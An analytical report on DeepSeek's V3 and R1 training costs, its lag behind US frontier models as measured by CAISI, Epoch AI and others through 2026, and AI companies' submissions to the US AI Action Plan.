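American companies seldom publish the cost of a training run. Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that DeepSeek compared with V3, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o, which DeepSeek also compared with V3, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 3 to 15 times as many as V3. *LLMs4All* (2025) cites $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, but that model came out in early 2023, and training has become cheaper every year since.

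All of this is far from the strongest version of the claim, repeated in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. That would mean those models cost about $280 million each. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may well have cost that much, but it was far larger and came out after V3. OpenAI has also trained a smaller model cheaply. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, less than V3 cost.

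Comparing DeepSeek's final run with an American company's whole budget produces much larger ratios. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of research and development (R&D) compute spending that goes to final runs, using press reports of OpenAI's finances and the stock-market filings of two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, generated training data and unreleased models. These estimates are rough, particularly for MiniMax, where one video model of uncertain cost makes up a large part of the total.

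| Company | Final training runs | Wider spending |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $5.9 million (V3 and R1 only) | $1.3–1.6 billion on servers over several years |
| OpenAI | about $500 million (several models) | $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 |
| MiniMax | about $32 million (several models) | $141 million on R&D compute in a year |
| Z.ai | about $27 million (several models) | $216 million on R&D compute in a year |

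OpenAI's $5 billion is about 850 times DeepSeek's $5.9 million, but DeepSeek's figure excludes experiments, which make up most of OpenAI's. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the other three companies, V3 and R1 would imply between $26 million and $61 million of R&D compute. This range is only illustrative, because DeepSeek also released other models and may have worked differently.

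DeepSeek may have needed fewer experiments because a company behind the leaders can read their papers, train on their models' outputs, or know that something is possible, and so skip much of the expensive search. Denain and Wu expected followers to devote a larger share of their spending to final training runs for this reason. MiniMax fits the pattern but Z.ai doesn't, so they drew no firm conclusion. If the effect is real, part of DeepSeek's saving came from following other companies. That would make the saving less impressive as engineering, but an American company that had paid to be first would still be at a cost disadvantage.

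### Whether V3 was on trend

Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure and argued that it should not have surprised anyone. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year as researchers found better methods and chips improved. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote in late January 2025, so an equally good model should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much to train. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, a gap he equated with halving the training cost.

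4 (a year of progress) × 2 (lower quality) = 8

A model like V3 could therefore cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier and still be on trend. Since Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". The new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to achieve the expected cost reduction.

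Other estimates of the rate are close to Amodei's. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* estimates that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year, not counting cheaper chips or better methods for the later stages of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a third estimate, by Gundlach and colleagues, also of about threefold. Amodei described V3 as 7 to 10 months newer than the American models it came close to. At Epoch AI's rate, and with Amodei's allowance for quality, V3 should have been 3.8 to 5 times cheaper to train than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, slightly above that range.

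Amodei's allowance for quality is the weak step in his argument. He runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter chip controls, and DeepSeek's own tests gave mixed results. V3 beat a later version of Sonnet by 90.2 percent to 78.3 on mathematics problems, but lost by 42.0 to 50.8 on fixing faults in real software. If the two models were equally good overall, the trend predicts a training cost only 1.9 to 3.2 times lower. DeepSeek beat that prediction, but by far less than a factor of fifty.

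V3 looks more exceptional beside Meta's largest open model, Llama 3 405B, which it matched or beat with about a tenth of the compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold saving should take about two years, but Meta had released its model only months earlier. Epoch AI nevertheless said the improvement was not "highly unusual". A more efficient design explains the saving better than the few months between the releases. DeepSeek was probably ahead of the best American open models in efficiency, though Epoch AI guessed that it was still about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

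*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post from December 2025, argues that the cost of reaching a level others have already reached falls much faster than threefold a year. If so, V3 was even less remarkable. Reasoning models complicate any such measure, a point acknowledged in the discussion below the post, because they can do better by computing more each time someone uses them. This shifts some of the cost from the developer's training run to the user.

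Investors had feared that efficient training would reduce demand for chips. Amodei and Epoch AI both predicted that companies would instead put the savings into better models. Spending did rise, as they expected. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

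### The price of using the models

In January 2025, R1's price was about a twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to profit margins, since DeepSeek sold access at close to its own cost while OpenAI added a large markup. DeepSeek had also lowered its costs by compressing the working memory that a model keeps of a conversation, by about 93 percent per query according to Patel and colleagues. They noted that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1.

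A price per token can also mislead, because models need different numbers of tokens to do the same job. For output alone,

cost of a solved task = tokens used × price per token

In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for its V4 Pro model and OpenAI charged $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. Suppose V4 Pro needed 20,000 tokens to solve a problem and GPT-5.4 mini needed 10,000. DeepSeek's answer would cost 7 cents and OpenAI's 4.5 cents, even though DeepSeek charged less per token. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the number of tokens they use matters to the cost of an answer.

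CAISI, the government's AI testing center, measured the cost of doing tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best, V3.1, for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Readers might be suspicious of the results because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced them as proof that "American AI dominates".

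In its next evaluation, reported in May 2026, CAISI found instead that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI would not have published that result if it only wanted to flatter American companies, so its earlier finding is somewhat more credible too.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* compared the model's cost only with that of GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding American models that were much weaker than V4 Pro or much more expensive per token. It counted only tasks that both models solved, so the cost of failed attempts was left out. The result also depends on the mix of tokens, since DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input but only about a fifth as much for input the system had recently processed and stored.

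DeepSeek's prices have since changed. By November 2026, it was charging $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro at peak times and half that off-peak, according to *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026). The gap in list prices can still be very large. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported in August that DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash charged 28 cents for the same amount of output that cost $25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But these are again prices per token, and the same report said OpenAI cut the price of one of its models by 80 percent within three weeks of launch.

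### Which versions of the claim hold up

DeepSeek probably did train V3 with about $5.6 million worth of chip time, and R1 with about $0.3 million more. These figures do not cover the full cost of developing the models, and DeepSeek never said they did. V3's final training run cost less than those of competing American models, most likely by a factor of 3 to 15. The claim that it cost a fiftieth as much has little support, and the claim that DeepSeek did for millions what had cost Americans billions compares a single run with a company's budget.

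Whether DeepSeek's models were cheaper to use than OpenAI's depended on the date. R1 was much cheaper than o1 at launch, V3.1 was more expensive than GPT-5 mini eight months later, and V4 Pro was usually cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini in the spring of 2026. Some people in Washington cited the six million dollars as evidence that China could now do without large amounts of compute and that chip controls were therefore pointless. The evidence supports this version of the cost claim least, because DeepSeek had used a small part of a large stock of chips.

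## How many months behind the United States DeepSeek was

Investors cared most about how much DeepSeek had spent, while politicians cared more about how close China was to catching up. Public estimates of DeepSeek's lag in 2025 ranged from "far behind" to none, and two members of the Trump administration gave opposite impressions less than four months apart. The estimates differed partly for political reasons and partly because people were measuring different things.

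### What people said in 2025

In a television interview on January 28, the day after the market fall, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at three to six months. He said that R1 was "basically comparable" to OpenAI's o1, "which came out about four months ago", according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He added that Chinese companies were "catching up very, very fast".

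In June he repeated the number at an Amazon conference in Washington. "Maybe they're three to six months," he said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*. "It's a very close race." The White House later explained that he meant AI models, not chips, in which it considered China years behind. His estimate was the same as in January, though it should have fallen if Chinese companies had been catching up very fast since then.

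In its March proposals for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI wrote that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and that R1's reasoning was at best on par with several US models. These claims are compatible, since a company can be behind and gaining. But R1's level on one date could show only that the lead was not wide. To show that it was narrowing, OpenAI needed to compare the gap on at least two dates.

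*China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment*, published in The Diplomat in January, went further. It called R1 as good as the leading US models and suggested that China "might be in the lead". It said people had thought American start-ups were two to three years ahead before DeepSeek. But in September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", according to NIST, the standards agency in his department.

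### R1 and o1

OpenAI released o1 in stages. A preview came out on September 12, 2024, and the full model reached ChatGPT subscribers on December 5. Outside developers could build on it from December 17, the date that Epoch AI uses for o1. R1 followed on January 20, 2025, 130 days after the preview and 46 days after the full model. Sacks counted his "four months" from the preview. If R1 equaled the full o1, it was only 46 days behind.

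DeepSeek's own tests partly supported the shorter figure. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for the full o1. It scored lower than o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 71.5 percent to o1's 75.7.

Broader comparisons favored the longer gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Progress Index, a combined measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For R1 the gap was 130 days, or 4.3 months, which implies that the o1 preview had already reached R1's level. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the same figure, based on several benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) where R1 first crossed score levels that the preview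 had crossed in September.

Epoch AI's data also fit this. The full o1 scores 142.7 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The updated R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 scores 142.2 in a later version of the data. If the update was an improvement, the January version must have been somewhat below the full o1. The scores are uncertain by several points, so this is only supporting evidence.

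DeepSeek had been further behind in ordinary chat models. SemiAnalysis found that V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, averaging 94.1 points on four benchmarks to GPT-4o's 95.5, but OpenAI had first released GPT-4o in May. That gap of about seven months is at the lower end of the range Amodei gave for V3. DeepSeek probably followed faster with R1 because reasoning models were new. The training that turned V3 into R1 cost only about $0.3 million, and American companies had not yet had time to build a long lead by spending far more on the same method.

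The best American model was also not yet public when R1 came out. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, a month earlier, on December 20, 2024, but did not release it until April 16, 2025. People could compare R1 only with released models, and it looked nearly equal to the best of those, at least on mathematics.

### Looking backward and looking forward

The lag is measured backward from the Chinese model to an earlier American one. One can also measure forward from the American model to see how long China takes to match it. For R1, the American model to match is o3. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched it in December 2025, scoring 146.5 on Epoch AI's index to o3's 147.3. That was more than seven months after o3's release and more than eleven after its announcement. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, passed o3 in January 2026 with Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2.

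By the backward measure, DeepSeek was about four months behind when it released R1. By the forward measure, it was most of a year behind, because it needed that long to match the best model OpenAI had announced by then. Politicians who want to know how much time a lead gives the United States need the forward measure. Nobody could have known it in January 2025 without forecasting, which is one reason most published estimates use the backward measure.

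The backward measure counts from the date an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. When an American company releases a much better model, that lag doesn't change, but the difference in scores grows immediately. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones that year by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. But the leading models had been gaining 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, and at that rate 8 points takes about seven months, so quoting the four-month figure makes the gap look smaller.

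A month of lag is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning improve by 6 points a year. At that older pace, it would take more than nine months to make the progress that now takes four.

Unreleased models further complicate the estimates. If an American company privately reached R1's level before September 2024, the true lag was longer than 130 days, a problem Raschka acknowledges. Counting from o3's announcement instead of its release adds almost four months to the lag of any model that later matched it. More recently, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic's employees could use the company's Mythos Preview model from February 24, 2026, and that a limited group got access in April. Anthropic's first public model of about that level, Claude Fable 5, came out in June, three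 and a half months after employees got Mythos Preview.

Chinese companies must also have unreleased models, so some of this effect cancels out. But scaling01, a pseudonymous analyst, argues that American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could add about a month to the real gap.

### Who chooses the tests

Companies usually publish benchmark results when they announce a new model. A company can choose benchmarks that suit its model, and it may have trained the model on similar problems or even, by accident, on the test questions. These factors can affect the estimated gap in months more than the choice of dates does.

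DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. According to NIST, DeepSeek's own figures put the model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests after seeing the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
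|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | school competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

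V4 Pro was close to the American models on mathematics, science and a well-known software test. It was far behind on hacking, on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions only a few outside parties may have seen. DeepSeek had not reported results for any of the three.

*How far behind are open models?* supports CAISI on this point with mostly different data. It uses 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. For each benchmark, it sets a series of score levels and counts the months between the first closed model to cross each level and the first open one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The gap is probably smaller on public benchmarks because developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material resembling those tests.

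Private benchmarks can make the gap look larger than it is. Outsiders often test open models on other companies' servers to keep the questions from the developers, and a badly configured server can lower the score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and has access to most of its problems. CAISI avoided the server problem by running V4 Pro on hardware it controlled and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own GPQA result.

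### CAISI's two evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI had first evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the May update of R1, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Thirteen of these measured performance, and the rest covered matters such as security and censorship. V3.1 was the best of the DeepSeek models, but the best American model beat it on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

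NIST announced this result as a difference in tasks solved, and it doesn't translate directly into months. For the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI used a statistical method that does. Psychologists developed item response theory to work out, from a set of exam results, how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. In the simple version it uses, the chance that a model solves a task is

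p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, p is one half. It rises toward 1 as ability exceeds difficulty and falls toward 0 as ability drops below it. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. It can compare models that took different sets of tests because the method accounts for how hard each set was.

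CAISI converts the abilities to a points scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released the same week, scored 1260. Take a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, so that its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5 is 460 points higher, so its odds are

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5 to 1

and its chance of success is 12.5 ÷ 13.5, or about 93 percent. A lag of eight months may sound small, but on tasks of this difficulty V4 Pro would fail about seven times as often as GPT-5.5.

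To convert points to months, CAISI plotted the scores of the leading American and Chinese models against their release dates and fitted a trend line to each group. The American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one, which is consistent with the simpler comparison between V4 Pro and GPT-5.

### How far to trust CAISI

CAISI reports a margin of error of about 28 points each for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, which would barely change the 93 percent. This margin covers statistical noise but not the choice of tests. CAISI weighted five fields equally and tested V4 Pro with only one benchmark each in two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, so those two benchmarks made up two fifths of the weight. V4 Pro did badly on both, and CAISI estimated the hacking result from a sample of the tasks. With a different but equally defensible set of fields, the lag could easily have been a month or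 two shorter or longer.

The method also summarizes each model with a single measure of ability, though V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and solved less than half as many hacking challenges. The hacking result matters much more for policy on cyberattacks, but a school choosing a mathematics tutor could ignore it.

Test conditions can also shift the scores. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt that the company had supplied. CAISI also limited how many tokens models could use on software and hacking tasks, which keeps the comparison fair in one sense but may count against models that reason at greater length. Outsiders cannot repeat the PortBench test because it is kept secret to prevent developers from training on it.

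The political objection is that CAISI belongs to a department whose head, Lutnick, wanted a particular answer. He credited the 2025 evaluation to President Trump's Action Plan, which had ordered CAISI to study Chinese models, and used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI called the results preliminary, said its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", and denied that they showed any model to be superior in general, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. MeriTalk then reported the 20 percent gap as if it applied to all tasks, though CAISI had found it only in software engineering and hacking.

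Lutnick's remarks cast more doubt on his summary of the tests than on the tests themselves. CAISI later gave Chinese models credit in places, and other groups with no stake in Lutnick's argument have reached similar numbers. It also isn't obvious which answer the administration preferred. Lutnick wanted DeepSeek to be far behind so that buyers would choose American products, while Sacks cited a close race as a reason to hold back regulation.

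### Other estimates

Epoch AI found that American companies had built every leading model on its index since 2023. Chinese models had trailed by 7 months on average, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. R1's gap was therefore near the short end of the range, and CAISI's figure of 8 months for V4 Pro is close to the average.

Estimates of the lag tend to be shorter for open-weight models. Epoch AI put their average lag at three months in October 2025, and its estimate for early 2026 was the four months mentioned above. These figures look inconsistent with the seven-month average for Chinese models, since the strongest open-weight models were mostly Chinese. One reason for the difference is that the seven-month average goes back to 2023, when China was much further behind. Individual models also differ from the average. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest Chinese models in Epoch AI's spring data,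 scored 151.6 in April 2026. That score is between those of GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), which suggests a lag of five to eight months.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, compares scores instead of dates. Its 2025 edition used a leaderboard on which people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.26 percent in January 2024 and by 1.70 percent in February 2025, just after R1's release. A percentage of such a rating has no clear meaning, because the rating's zero point is arbitrary. Voters judge style as well as correctness, and many everyday questions are too easy to separate the best models. The figures do show that the gap shrank during 2024, but they are little help in estimating how far behind China still was on difficult work.

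In tests of hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no connection to Lutnick's department, V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found the opposite trend across a wider range of tests, with the gap smallest around the release of R1 and growing since. Both may be right, because the gap could have narrowed in hacking while widening in other areas.

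### The gap in the second half of 2026

By the middle of 2026 other Chinese companies had overtaken DeepSeek. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI judged it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which makes the lag about six months. V4 Pro's lag was eight months, but the two figures are not directly comparable because CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weak fields, from the comparison. Z.ai's own claim was again more favorable. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between two Anthropic models released within the previous two months, while CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse on PortBench than an Anthropic model from February.

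A month later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks for the first time". The article disclosed that Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, whose new model it also covered.

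Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of those three models had been out for seven weeks, so at face value K3 had almost caught up. But scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tests involved images or agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools), and none covered long documents, hacking or advanced mathematics. K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, which Moonshot had left out.

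In the same analysis, the lag depended heavily on the index. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, based on a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated. Both ranges come from comparing K3 with the American models just above and just below it. Fitting trend lines through many models gave longer lags of 2.9 and 6.1 months, respectively, because this method treats a sudden jump by one company as partly luck.

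Others also doubted that K3 had caught up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six, and thought it did better on benchmarks than in practice. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of writing attacks on the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in about half of theirs. K3 was still better at these tasks than GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

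Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer. It became available on October 23 and scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. No earlier open-weight model had scored so high relative to the leading closed models.

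Results from real use were less impressive. Agent Arena ranks models by signs of success and failure in users' own sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models there but 13th overall, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (问舟, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, Moonshot's own table put it within a percentage point of Opus 5.5 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The Agent Arena rank doesn't show how many months behind the model was, since a few companies can fill many of the places above it, but the contrast between the two results fits the pattern in the earlier tests.

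Raschka used the Progress Index because Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its Intelligence Index, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro equaled Claude Fable 5.1. The lag was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights, or 52 days if measured on October 23, when people could first use the model. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. K3.1 Pro then had 337 points, and the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

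| Chinese model | Released | Estimated lag at release | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 months | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months | NIST |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3.1 months | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.1 months | Raschka |

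The table's figures come from different methods, so they should not be read as a single downward trend. Raschka's three figures use the same method and fall from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. However, the Progress Index covers only publicly available models, and CAISI's private tests have usually found longer lags than public tests.

K3.1 Pro also arrived sooner than one forecast implied. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview around March 2027, and thought Fable 5 was about as good as Mythos Preview. By the autumn, K3.1 Pro had scored above Fable 5 on the Progress Index. The forecast used a different index, so this result doesn't refute it outright.

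The gap was wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored best among the open-weight models Epoch AI evaluated and matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

### Which claims held up

Sacks's January 2025 estimate of three to six months was good for R1, which was about four months behind. It was still reasonable in June 2025, because when the updated R1 came out in late May, developers had been able to use the full o1, which scored about the same, for a little over five months. His range was too low for V3, and it would have been too low for V4 Pro on CAISI's tests. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Sacks, who had left the White House, put the lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through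 overregulation. Both ends of his range were three months higher than in January 2025, and his conclusion about regulation was the same.

OpenAI was right that the lead was "not wide", if a few months counts as not wide. Its claim that the lead was narrowing described the previous year well but was a poor guide to the following one. Sacks's "very, very fast" was a poor guide to that year too. On most broad measures, the gap stayed about the same or grew between early 2025 and the spring of 2026, and the clearest signs of narrowing came with Moonshot's models in the second half of 2026.

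R1 was behind the best American models, although some people called it their equal. It came close to the full o1 on mathematics and programming, but o1-preview had reached its general level four months earlier, and OpenAI had already announced o3. Neither the tests at the time nor any later estimate up to December 2026 supported the suggestion that China might be in the lead.

Lutnick's "trailing far behind" is harder to assess because he gave no number. V3.1 scored lower than the best American model on almost every test, and much lower in hacking. But even the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for V4 Pro is far shorter than the two to three years that people had assumed before DeepSeek.

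## DeepSeek in the making of the AI Action Plan

On February 6, 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what should go into the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered two weeks earlier. Several AI companies used their replies to explain what DeepSeek's success meant for US policy. The administration published the plan on July 23, so one can compare it with the companies' requests.

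People had until March 15 to comment. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments on March 21, and OSTP published more than 10,000 in April. Many respondents praised open-source AI, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025). OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, had not expected so many replies to a request from "this office no one's really heard of". In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he recalled hearing from AI companies, financial firms, civil society groups and Hollywood stars.

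### OpenAI's argument from DeepSeek

On March 13, OpenAI submitted 15 pages signed by Chris Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. Lehane (2025) wrote that R1 was noteworthy "not because of its capabilities" but "as a gauge of the state of this competition". By this he meant competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which he said was determined to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" but offered no evidence of either. He had better grounds for warning that Chinese law could force the company to hand over users' data, or that the government could make it tamper with its models. Someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends DeepSeek no data but would still be exposed to any harmful behavior hidden in the model.

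He then listed four advantages for China. Its authoritarian government can quickly gather money, energy and engineers, and it can press poorer countries to adopt Chinese AI when it finances their infrastructure. The other two came from the law in democratic countries.

American states were considering their own AI laws, and Lehane argued that these would be easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. American companies would have to pay to comply while their Chinese competitors avoided the cost, which he called "regulatory arbitrage". He was right about enforcement, since California can sue a company with offices in San Francisco far more easily than one in Hangzhou. But the same is true of federal law, so his argument counts against almost any American rule on AI, not just state laws. Lehane also complained that companies would face a patchwork of different state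 rules. He cited 781 AI-related bills introduced that year, though most bills never become law, and he did not estimate the cost of complying.

Lehane made the same argument about copyright. American AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of copyrighted text and rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Lehane wrote that Chinese developers would use this material regardless of the law. If they have "unfettered access to data" and American companies lose fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

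DeepSeek is poor evidence for this. R1 improved on V3 mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which did not depend on having more copyrighted text than OpenAI had. American companies had not lost fair use, and they could still buy licenses if they lost in court. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called it absurd to suggest that the United States would immediately lose to China if companies had to pay for data. (Its writer disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic.) More than 400 Hollywood figures told OSTP that AI companies should negotiate licenses, as other industries do. However, negotiating with every owner of the text in a training set of trillions of words would be slow and perhaps impossible, so a strict ruling could do real damage even if it did not end the race.

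OpenAI asked for three things that followed from this picture of the race. It wanted a voluntary partnership in which companies would tell the government about their models' risks and capabilities and get protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, a bill the governor had vetoed in 2024. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law. On copyright, OpenAI wanted the government to defend the freedom to train on protected works, including by weighing in on lawsuits. It also suggested that data centers in friendly countries could face a ban on Chinese equipment, and on Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks.

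All three requests would have helped OpenAI commercially. The New York Times was suing it for copyright infringement, state liability rules could have been expensive, and DeepSeek was giving away a rival to a product that OpenAI sold. A critic quoted by GZERO Media (2025) said OpenAI felt threatened by cheap open models and was using "the national security narrative to advance their commercial goals". OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to check each step of its argument, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a policy that benefits a company can also be good for the country.

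OpenAI had also wanted most of this before R1. Lehane wrote that the proposals came from OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint*, first published on January 13, a week before R1's release. The exception was the copyright section, which he described as an update.

### What the other companies asked for

Google submitted its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) on the same day that OpenAI filed its own submission, and made two of the same requests without mentioning DeepSeek. It asked the government to override state laws on frontier models and to preserve the copyright exceptions that AI training depends on. Google said that America led the world in AI but that its lead was "not assured". It mentioned China only when discussing patents. The number of US patents granted to Chinese owners had grown by over 30 percent in a year, and Google wanted to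 keep an inexpensive procedure for challenging patents that the government had granted by mistake.

Google's other requests also suited its business. It complained that Biden's last chip export rule disproportionately burdened American cloud providers, such as Google. It argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. It also proposed that a model tested by its home government should need no further tests abroad, which would spare companies that sell in many countries from repeated testing.

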